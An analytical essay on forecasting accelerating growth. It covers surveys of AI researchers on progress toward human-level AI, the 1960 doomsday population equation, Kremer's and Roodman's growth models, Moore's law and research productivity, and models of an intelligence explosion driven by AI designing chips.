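Sequencing kept getting cheaper after the project ended, but not at a steady rate. By NHGRI's estimates, sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001, $7 million in October 2007, a little under $8,000 in October 2011 and about $500 in May 2022. The cost halved about every 20 months until October 2007. After laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, it halved every five months until October 2011, and then every 32 months. If the 2007 to 2011 rate had continued, sequencing a genome would have cost a dollar by early 2017.

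Many people hoped that cheap genomes would lead to a flood of new medicines. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though sequencing and chemical screening had become enormously more efficient over the same decades. They suggest that the causes include stricter regulation and the growing stock of cheap, effective older drugs that any new drug has to beat. They also think companies overrated mass screening as a way to find drugs that work in patients. A 2020 follow-up that Scannell co-wrote found that the decline had stopped around 2010.

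Companies kept producing new drugs by spending more. The number approved each year stayed roughly flat for decades, so the total grew roughly linearly. At that rate, after sixty years of approvals, the next ten years would add about a sixth as many drugs as the previous sixty. A forecaster in 2001 could have correctly predicted the price of sequencing a genome and still been badly wrong about medicine.

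### Five per cent in twenty years

In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson forecast when AI would reach human-level abilities from the share of progress already made. Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher until 1993, guessed that in the areas he knew best, the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from where it stood twenty years earlier to human-level abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others with twenty years in the field, at a conference on probabilistic methods he had just attended, roughly agreed. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and he later put the figure at two to four centuries.

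Hanson kept asking researchers he met at talks, workshops and private events, and added their answers to the post until 2017. The answers ranged from less than 0.5%, for software that explains things in terms people understand, to 20%, for natural language processing. Two people said that computers had matched or passed humans at solving constraint satisfaction problems (finding values that obey a set of rules, as in timetabling) twenty years earlier. The sample was about 15 people, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, described it as the people Hanson "happened to ask".

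AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected the answers in a table. The summary on its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) mentions only one person who had seen acceleration, but the table, which includes later answers, lists four. Three respondents saw no change in pace, two saw a slowdown, and the rest did not address this. Three of the four who reported acceleration answered in 2015 or 2016 and placed it within the previous two to five years, so Hanson's first respondents could hardly have noticed it in 2012.

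The table below gives the years left until the job is finished, for the typical answer of 5% and for a share of 1%.

| How the total grows | Years left if 5% is done after 20 years | Years left if 1% is done after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| By a constant amount each year | 380 | 1,980 |
| Doubling every 20 years | 86 | 133 |
| Doubling every 5 years | 22 | 33 |

These figures assume the field started from nothing. Hanson measured progress from the field's level twenty years earlier. If the doubling applies to that starting level, the 86-year forecast falls to 68 years and the 22-year forecast to 21. If the true share is a fifth of the estimate, the constant-rate forecast grows by 1,600 years, but the forecast with a five-year doubling time grows by only about 12.

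The reports of no acceleration don't settle which row is right, and they count less against the middle row than they seem to. If a field's level doubles over twenty years, 59% of the gains come in the second decade, and people judging from memory could easily miss the difference. With a five-year doubling time, 80% of the gains come in the second decade, which would be hard to miss. But Grace (2015), the founder of AI Impacts, raised the possibility in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that researchers who expect steady exponential growth do not call it acceleration. Someone who thinks in percentages would see such growth as a constant pace.

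The computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold over the twenty years that the first respondents had in mind. If they made 5% of the progress with that much growth, then continuing at a constant rate for another 380 years would require computing power to grow by a further factor of 10^57, which is physically absurd. Critics of Hanson's forecast infer that progress must speed up as computing power grows, so that most of it comes late. But perceived progress might instead rise with the logarithm of computing power, as chess ratings do, and then the forecast would become longer once computing power stopped growing so fast. Anyone who thinks that missing ideas are the real obstacle will reject the calculation altogether.

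### The larger surveys

In 2016, AI Impacts and academic collaborators put Hanson's question to a larger group by surveying authors from two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results. Respondents who got this question considered where their area stood when they entered it and where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at its tasks. They then estimated what fraction of that distance the area had covered so far.

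AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated 107 of these answers, assuming a constant rate of progress. The median wait was 36 years from 2020, or until 2056. The same calculation on Hanson's answers gives 372 years, or 2392. In the larger survey, 67% said progress in their area was accelerating, compared with 44% of those who answered in Hanson's.

Much of the gap between 36 and 372 years comes from differences in experience. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight people who met that condition implied a median of 142 years, while the answers of those with less than ten years implied 24. Acceleration would produce some difference of this kind, because veterans average over the slow early years. If progress doubled every five years and everyone saw it accurately, a researcher with twenty years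 in the field would extrapolate to a wait about twice as long as one with five years. The gap in the survey was nearly sixfold, so either progress sped up more sharply than that or, as AI Impacts suggests, newcomers overrate the progress they have seen, but eight veterans are too few to show which.

Grace noticed in 2015 that researchers who were willing to name a date put human-level AI thirty or forty years away, far sooner than the 5 to 10% answers implied. One of her explanations was that people are overoptimistic when they predict a completion date directly, as they are about their own projects. In 2016 the mismatch disappeared, at least at the median, where the direct question also gave 2056. The agreement may be luck. Other wordings of the question about dates produced less consistent answers, and the veterans' shares still pointed to 2162.

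The later rounds kept nearly all the 2016 questions, but their headline results are dates rather than shares. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms the overlap in questions for the third round. Researchers answered the fourth round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The table gives the year by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of each milestone.

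| Survey round | Respondents | Machines better at every task | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the latest round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The 2016 round's forecast of 2061 differs from the 2056 above because individual forecasts can be combined in more than one way. Over eight years, the expected wait for the first milestone fell from 45 years to 18. If progress had matched researchers' expectations, the forecast date would have stayed the same. Some of the shift may have come from a change in the sample, since the first two rounds drew on two conferences and the latest on six venues. Only about 10% of those invited to the latest round replied, and the survey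 team thinks the sample underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less. The answers also predate almost two years of the progress measured in a later section.

The two date columns are hard to reconcile. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation would be automatable, yet respondents put the second milestone 56 years after the first. In 2023, Korzekwa and co-authors reported an even larger gap of 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys and adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

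### Counting bases and judging distance

The 2003 genome sequence was not quite complete either. It left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not handle, and researchers filled these in only in 2022. But including the missing 8% changes the remaining distance to completion by only about an eighth of a doubling.

Researchers agree far less about what human level means. Two of Hanson's respondents thought constraint satisfaction had been at or past human level for twenty years. Francesca Rossi, who worked on the closely related problem of constraint reasoning, estimated that her field had come 10% of the way and was slowing down. The three could not plausibly have disagreed that much about what the programs could do, so presumably they had different human abilities in mind.

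Researchers' estimate of the total work can also grow along with the part they have done. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that this happens because each success, from recognizing images to passing the bar exam, teaches them how much more human-level ability involves. Hanson tried to guard against a related problem by asking about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, which stops respondents from using hindsight to pick out the areas that happened to do well. This does not tell them how much work is left, and AI Impacts' notes, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, record his view that nobody has a good sense of how much research human-level AI still needs.

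A genome laboratory could count its bases every month and calculate the doubling time from the totals. Hanson's survey doesn't allow a similar calculation, because almost everyone answered only once, each about a different field and by their own standard. Two people did give figures for natural language. Claire Cardie said in 2013 that the field had come 20% of the way in twenty years, and Henry Kautz said in 2016 that it had come 10% and that progress had noticeably accelerated.

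## World population and output since antiquity

We have no unit for measuring the distance to human-level AI, but historians can estimate how many people were alive at a given date. Their estimates cover thousands of years, which is long enough to distinguish between different growth laws. For most of that time, the world's population seems to have grown faster than exponentially. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois extrapolated this pattern to a date when the population would become infinite.

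### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that growth per person should rise with the size of a human population because people can communicate. In their view, a human population acts less like a group of rivals than like a coalition in a game against nature, and a larger coalition plays better. Biologists usually assume instead that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so their numbers level off along the S-shaped logistic curve.

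They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, threw out those that seemed to copy one another, and fitted the curve

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the population and t is the year. The typical gap between the estimates and the curve was 7%. The feedback exponent p comes out at 2.01, so each doubling takes half the time left before the singularity. The point 0.87 of the way through 2026 is 13 November, a Friday, and they gave a margin of 5.5 years either way. They added that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300. Their great-great-grandchildren would not starve, they wrote, but would be "squeezed to death".

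The table compares the formula with current United Nations (UN) estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2015 | 15.5 | 7.5 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The date brought the paper back into the news. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population fell behind it from about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the equation at the halfway point in 1994. Both are roughly right, because actual population and the equation's prediction crossed at about that time.

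The growth rate had fallen short of the formula earlier. During the 1980s population grew by 1.8% a year, when the formula required 2.4%. But population was already 8% above the formula's figure at the start of the 1960s, and the gap widened over that decade. Judged by the level alone, the forecast therefore looked successful for well over a decade after the growth law had stopped holding.

The equation was not far off for the first doubling after 1960. It implied that world population would double by 1993, and the doubling took about 38 years instead of 33. It also implied a second doubling, to 12 billion, by 2010. That may never happen, since the UN expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). If that projection holds, the future-to-past ratio for population, counted from today's 8.3 billion, will never exceed 0.24.

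Yakovenko (2025) puts the peak much sooner, around 2030. Under a hyperbola with p = 2, the inverse of population falls to zero in a straight line, but he finds that it has bent away from zero this century. He fits the bend with a curve that is symmetrical about its peak, so the early date depends partly on that choice.

Both Origo and UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) describe the 1960 forecast as exponential. Exponential growth at the 1960s rate of 2% a year would give about 11.6 billion people in November 2026, which is far milder than the actual forecast.

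### How more people could mean faster growth

Von Foerster and colleagues were electrical engineers, and their coalition against nature was more of a metaphor than a theory. An economist supplied the theory three decades later. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from an economy that farms a fixed amount of land. Its output is

Y = A N^α,

where A is technology and α is now the share of output that goes to labour. Since α is below 1, income per person falls as more people crowd onto the same land.

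The next assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that when income rises above subsistence, more children survive and population grows until income returns to subsistence. Better technology therefore raises population in the long run, but not average income. Population settles in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)), so if α is 2/3, doubling technology supports eight times as many people.

The last step is to link technology to population. One farmer's use of a better plough design does not stop another farmer from using it, so an invention is worth more in a larger population but takes no more work to make. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology. The growth rate of population is then also proportional to population, so dN/dt is proportional to N², which is the doomsday equation with p = 2.

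Growth can accelerate even if ideas do not build strongly on each other. Suppose each invention adds only a constant amount to technology, as in Philippon's account of the twentieth century. Kremer shows that the growth rate of population still rises roughly with the 2/3 power of population, so p is about 1.67, which is enough for a singularity. With a constant number of inventors, technology would have grown linearly. The acceleration comes from the extra people that technology feeds.

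Kremer's population series goes back a million years. By his figures, growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Across the whole series, each additional billion people was associated with an annual growth rate about half a percentage point higher.

The rise was uneven. Population more than tripled in the last millennium BC, from 50 million to 170 million, but grew by only 56% in the next thousand years, even though there were many more potential inventors. Kremer argues that the effects of plagues, wars and collapsing empires average out over long enough periods.

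### The regions that the sea cut off

A second test compares regions that were cut off from each other, rather than fitting a curve through time. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice caps raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If people produce ideas in proportion to their numbers, the larger regions should have advanced faster during the separation. Kremer compared the regions as they stood in about 1500, just after Columbus renewed contact.

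| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off.

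If size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included. That is decent evidence for so few cases, but the regions also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

Kremer's model fits the ranking better than the quantities. When he tuned it to match the Old World, it gave the Americas a density of 0.056, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. To get that match, he also had to make the feedback about six times as strong as he had measured in the world series. He suggests that historians may have underestimated the population of 10,000 BC, which would explain part of the discrepancy. The islands therefore support a link between population and invention but provide little evidence about the exponent.

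### Phases or one long curve

Robin Hanson had read the long record differently before the survey of AI researchers described above. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides the history of world output into phases of ordinary exponential growth.

| Phase | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
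| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

These phases fit the data with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison overstates the phases' advantage, since Hanson fitted them with eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has three.

In each phase, output doubled more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Hanson calculates that if the next transition is similar, the economy will eventually double every one to three weeks. Within six years of the new phase becoming noticeable, output would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He bases this on two or three earlier transitions, which is very little evidence, and the dates he derives for the next one range from 1976 to 2120.

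The industrial phase is a better test of Hanson's model. He modelled its arrival as gradual, with the old and new parts of the economy equally important in 2020. Growth that year should therefore have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, at about 5.5% a year, which would double output in under 13 years. World output actually took about 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. A simpler version of his model, which adds four exponentials, comes closer, with a final doubling time of 15 years.

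*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a post for Open Philanthropy, returned to the single curve but added random shocks. In the model, output follows a power law except when shocks push it off course, and each shock affects all later growth. Roodman fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and simulated 10,000 futures. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the probability that output would never become infinite was 1 in 10^69.

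Figures like that hold only if the model is right, and Roodman's own checks are evidence against it. He refitted the model to the data before each date and checked where that date's figure fell among the simulated paths. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the nineteenth century looks like the kind of break Hanson describes. The four figures since 1990 were all low in the simulated range. The fitted curve puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037, compared with about $142 trillion if growth continued at its 2000 to 2019 pace.

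Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, estimated that both population and output would reach a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Their margin of error does not overlap with that of the 1960 estimate. Estimates from hyperbolas fitted to much the same history range from 2004 to 2052, which is a good reason to distrust the error bars on any single date.

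### What the ancient figures rest on

All these fits use much the same data. Most of Kremer's series comes from the 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Angus Maddison, the best-known compiler of historical output, also drew heavily on that atlas for dates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). McEvedy and Jones admitted, half-jokingly, that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

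Estimates of ancient output are even less reliable than those of population. Hanson used estimates by DeLong (1998), who calculated early output from population. Roodman's starting figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. For most of history, then, output series are derived from population using Malthus's assumption, so they can't be independent evidence for a Malthusian model.

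Sources that did not rely on the atlas could differ greatly. For 4000 BC, McEvedy and Jones give 7 million people, while another series in Kremer's appendix gives 86.5 million. For the year 1, the estimates he lists range from 133 million to 300 million.

Kremer replies first that if historians underestimate the population at some date, growth after that date looks too fast, so random errors make low populations appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of his finding. Second, ancient growth was so close to zero that even a large proportional error in it is tiny compared with modern rates. These are good reasons to believe that growth was much faster in 1960 than in antiquity, but they don't help much in choosing between a hyperbola and a handful of phases, because that depends on the shape of the curve between those dates. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*,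 a writer who appears to be Roodman concedes that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal argument.

### Why the loop broke

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, by Roodman's account, and has since fallen by half. The Malthusian step failed. Technology kept improving, but people stopped having larger families as their incomes rose.

Kremer's fuller model produces this break without any outside cause. Families can only have children so fast, so once technology grows faster than population can, income per person starts to rise. Rising income at first means more surviving children, but past a certain income parents have fewer, partly because an hour spent on childcare costs more in lost wages, especially for women, and partly because people stay in education longer. Faster progress then slows population growth, which had to keep rising for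 the acceleration to continue.

Von Foerster and colleagues called for a birth rate of about half the 1960 level and expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. They mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one of the measures people had proposed. According to IBTimes UK, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, and most of the world reached that level without such a tax.

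The growth law failed almost sixty years before the predicted date, when the population was still under 4 billion and the world had not run out of food or space.

Growth in world output has slowed less than population growth. Poorer countries have been catching up with richer ones, and a growing share of people work in research. But the number of potential inventors no longer rises in proportion to wealth, and in Jones's equation the growth of research effort determines the long-run rate of economic growth. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as a cancelled singularity. In his account, industry could replace many workers with machines but could not turn money into researchers, and he suggests that AI might.

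### Whether AI labour would restore it

Tom Davidson developed this suggestion in 2021 in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. At 30%, annual output doubles every 2.6 years and rises over ten years by about 13 times its starting level.

Davidson's first argument is that AI able to do people's work would restore Kremer's loop. Output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, which would raise output. Companies can build computers far faster than families can raise children, so this loop could run faster than the old one. His second argument is that most of the models economists use to explain the steady growth of the last century also predict explosive growth once capital can substitute for labour. His third argument, which requires no model, is that growth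 has sped up greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be rash to rule out another speed-up.

An example from Roodman shows why such a loop accelerates. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four, which quadruples output because twice the inputs are used twice as productively. The economy can then invest four times as much, adding four units to each factor instead of one. Each factor rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises from 4 to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation. Human labour has not responded to output in this way over the last half-century, but AI labour would.

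*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that the result follows trivially from knife-edge assumptions, both in Davidson's work and in that of Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who also model AI that fully automates labour. Once AI does all the work, output depends only on inputs the economy can build more of. Growth then eventually fades if doubling all these inputs slightly less than doubles output, but goes to infinity if it slightly more than doubles output. On this view, the conclusion depends on which of these the modeller happens to assume.

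That is correct if technology is held constant, but technology improves too, so growth can accelerate under a considerably wider range of conditions. In the general version of Kremer's model, growth accelerates whenever the returns to research, r, exceed 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land. When land's share was a third, any r above 1/3 was enough. The same condition applies to an economy run by AI, with 1 − α now the share of everything that the economy cannot build more of. If that share is a tenth, doubling the machines multiplies output by only 1.87, but growth still accelerates if r exceeds 0.1.

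Kremer's figures imply an r of 2, because he assumed that technology grew by 2% a year while the population of the research-intensive countries grew by 1%. This estimate is too high because research effort has grown faster than population. If effort grew by 4% a year, r would be 1/2, which is still above either threshold.

Deciding which inputs cannot grow is harder. Land and minerals are among them, and when Roodman added natural resources to his model and let growth deplete them, the explosion turned into a collapse. Any work that AI cannot do also belongs in this group. If people still had to perform tasks worth 60% of output, an r of 1/2 would no longer be enough for acceleration. If Charles Jones is right about weak links, those tasks would take up a growing share of the economy as machines made everything else cheap, and the r needed for acceleration would rise.

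## Computer chips designed with computers

Engineers already use computers to design better computer chips, which creates a loop of this kind. In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge argued that automated design was already influencing progress in computing and gave people strong reasons to automate more of it (Sandberg, 2009, *An overview of models of technological singularity*). Chips improved at a nearly constant percentage rate for about half a century, whereas strong feedback would have made that rate rise.

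The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel. While that lasts, the next ten years add about 31 times as much as all earlier progress, so the doubling did not have to speed up for future progress to outweigh past progress.

### Eighteen times the research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared this growth with the research behind it, and found that keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The calculation, set out in the working paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), assumes that density, the number of transistors on a chip, grew at a steady, continuously compounded rate of 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. At that rate, density doubles every two years and grows about three-million-fold over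 the period.

To measure research effort, they added up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers around the world, then divided the total by the average income of US men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of such people the money could have hired, although some of it was spent on equipment and materials. That number grew by 6.8% a year.

In Jones's equation, when growth is steady, the returns to research, r, equal the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Here that is 35/6.8, or about 5. Counting doublings also gives about 5, since density doubled 21.5 times while effort doubled 4.2 times. The working paper also uses other definitions of which research counts, and each implies a different r.

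| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971 to 2014 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| Only the share that firms' patents suggest went into semiconductors | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| All research by chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other kinds of chip | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel's semiconductor research alone | 347-fold | 2.5 |

The Intel figure is the least informative because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its series mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

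Every row uses the growth rate of yearly research effort, but r depends on cumulative effort, and the two grow at the same rate only if the growth has gone on for a long time. The main estimate implies that by 1971 the industry had already done about fifteen years' worth of research at the 1971 level. If it had done only seven years' worth, cumulative effort rose 37-fold instead of 18-fold, and r is about 4. Discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, would also make r look too high if chip makers used them without paying for the research.

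None of these corrections brings r near 1, so a doubling of research effort produced several doublings of density. The 18-fold rise can give the opposite impression because Bloom and colleagues define research productivity by percentage growth. In absolute terms, a given amount of research added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971.

Still, the growth in research effort mattered a great deal. If no research is duplicated (λ = 1), r = 5.2 implies β = 0.19 and a feedback exponent p of about 0.8. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold, and its doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight.

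The exponent of 0.8 probably includes some of the help that computers gave to chip designers. A computer that cost a month's wages counts as a month of research whether the firm bought it in 1971 or 2014, although the later machine did far more calculation. The series can't separate the benefit of better tools from the difficulty of finding new ideas. It also doesn't show what would happen if machines replaced the engineers, because that never happened in those decades.

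### Two years, one year, half a year

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, considered that case in 1985. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simple version of his argument. Suppose machines do all the research, and each doubling of computing speed makes them work twice as fast. Growth then follows the hyperbola with p = 2. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

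The model that Solomonoff (1985) published in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* also includes money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac,

where R is the yearly spending on machine researchers and a sets the pace. The first equation says that cheaper computing lets the same budget add more machine researchers. The second says that computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. With only the original human community, it would double every four years, Solomonoff's estimate of the trend at the time.

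If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. Solomonoff calculated that c then reaches infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait for the singularity less than five times as long, because the falling price of computing offsets much of the cut.

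Solomonoff also gave a rough date. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would match the world's computer scientists. They would have cost 100 billion dollars then, but 100 million by 2025 if prices kept halving every four years. If ten million dollars a year were spent on machines from 2025, and someone had written the programs to run on them, his equations would reach infinity around 2036. He wrote that the equations would break down near that point, but thought the community could still grow at least a hundredfold between 2025 and 2036.

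### Moravec's threshold

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much of this depends on speed doubling with every generation of machines. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. Computer speed then follows ordinary Moore's law if a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, but reaches a singularity if computers add it at a rate proportional to their own speed.

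He thought the assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, so he weakened it. If computing power is only proportional to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially, but if it is proportional to the square of knowledge, the model again produces a singularity. The square could arise if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rose in proportion to knowledge.

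*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* restates the result in terms of generations, which makes it easier to see. Each generation of machines designs the next, and a generation that is twice as fast takes half as long to do so. The table gives the total time if the first generation takes two years.

| Speed of the nth generation, with the first as 1 | First 10 generations | First 1,000 generations | All generations |
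|---|---|---|---|
| n | 5.9 years | 15 years | no limit |
| n² | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 2^(n−1) | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4 years |

If successive generations work at speeds of 1, 2, 3 and so on, the total time they take grows without limit, although very slowly. Speeds must grow only slightly faster than this for the total to be finite. The total still has no limit if the nth generation is faster than the first by a factor of n log n, n log n log log n, or any longer product of this kind. It becomes finite if the last factor in any of these products is raised to a power even slightly above 1. Speed that doubles every generation grows much faster than any of these products, so the total time is finite.

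Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found the same narrow boundary for continuous growth. If dx/dt = x(1 + log x), then x follows the same kind of double exponential as Kurzweil's stronger law, but squaring the logarithm produces a singularity. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil argued that real progress stays finite. He doubted that anyone could justify a feedback exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds, but found an extra logarithm plausible. He said that doubling the number of people on the internet does not double its value to each of them.

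The mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec* quotes a more practical objection from the programmer Hal Finney. He thought knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people.

The chip record allows a rough test of Solomonoff's assumption that a community of constant size could keep computing power per dollar doubling at a constant pace. Bloom and colleagues' figures contradict this for chip density, where research had diminishing returns, but the correction is small. If machine researchers become more productive in step with density, p rises from about 0.8 to 1.8. Each doubling then takes 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%, and the whole series of doublings takes 4.7 years instead of 4. Even if duplicated work reduced λ to 3/4, the total would be only 5.8 years.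 Chip research got harder, but much too slowly to explain why the feedback loop never led to runaway growth.

### What held the real loop back

The main reason is that computers helped the researchers without replacing them. In one version of the model in Moravec's 1999 note, people and computers both add to knowledge, and computers gradually overtake people. Its early growth looks like ordinary Moore's law. But suppose that in 1971 computers had contributed 1% as much to chip research as people did, and that this contribution could substitute for people's work and grew with computing power. With density doubling every two years, the model would have reached infinity in 1984.

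Computers surely contributed something, so their contribution can't have grown in this way. Decisions such as which materials to try and what to do when a process failed remained weak links of the kind Charles Jones describes. If half of a two-year design cycle is work only people can do, the cycle will never fall below a year, however fast computers become.

Much of the remaining work was hard to hand over to machines. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, that chip research often relies on specialised knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices. Engineers also have to test new hardware physically, which makes it harder to give a machine quick feedback on its work.

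Better designs also take time to become working machines. Solomonoff's series leaves three months for the fourth doubling and six weeks for the fifth. In that time someone would have to design the new chips, manufacture them and replace the old machines. Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories can begin printing a new design within weeks, but that it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. They base the second figure on Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, whose sales had been doubling about every twelve months. A new factory takes years to build, and some of the equipment takes longer to develop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits, would take decades.

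Budgets had to grow too. Better chips brought in money for more research, but research effort rose by only about 14% with each doubling of density, compared with 100% in Solomonoff's simple version. On the estimate of β above, each doubling also required about 14% more research than the last, so the extra effort was just enough to keep the doubling time at two years. The two figures match because the estimate assumes steady growth. Bloom and colleagues report that research programmes often treated the doubling of density as a target, so growth may have been steady partly because companies spent whatever it took to stay on schedule.

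### The two hardware loops

Davidson and colleagues consider what would happen if AI removed the need for people, and they distinguish two hardware loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does all the thinking now done by researchers at companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. The resulting chips run more and better AI researchers. In the chip production loop, robots also mine the materials and build and run the factories, so chips increase in number as well as quality.

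They put the chance that the chip technology loop alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 65%. Their main evidence is that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. This is close to the r for density, though it is a different measure. The loop accelerates if r is above 1, so the margin seems comfortable.

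However, AI would directly multiply only the thinking, not the laboratories, test equipment and experimental factories. Progress may also become harder near physical limits. Davidson and colleagues lower their estimate of r for both reasons but still expect it to be above 1.

How far r falls depends on how well thinking can substitute for equipment. In the simplest model, with equipment held fixed, r is multiplied by thinking's share of research effort, so an r of 5 stays above 1 as long as that share is more than a fifth. If progress has to wait for physical experiments that nobody can shorten or avoid, extra thinking adds much less than this model implies. Nobody can work out from the historical data how well thinking substitutes for equipment, because people, equipment and budgets all grew together.

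For the chip production loop, the estimate is about 80%. The reasoning is much the same as for an economy run by AI. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, so output grows exponentially even without new ideas, and any improvement in the robots makes growth faster than exponential. Scarce minerals could make it slower than exponential, but Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

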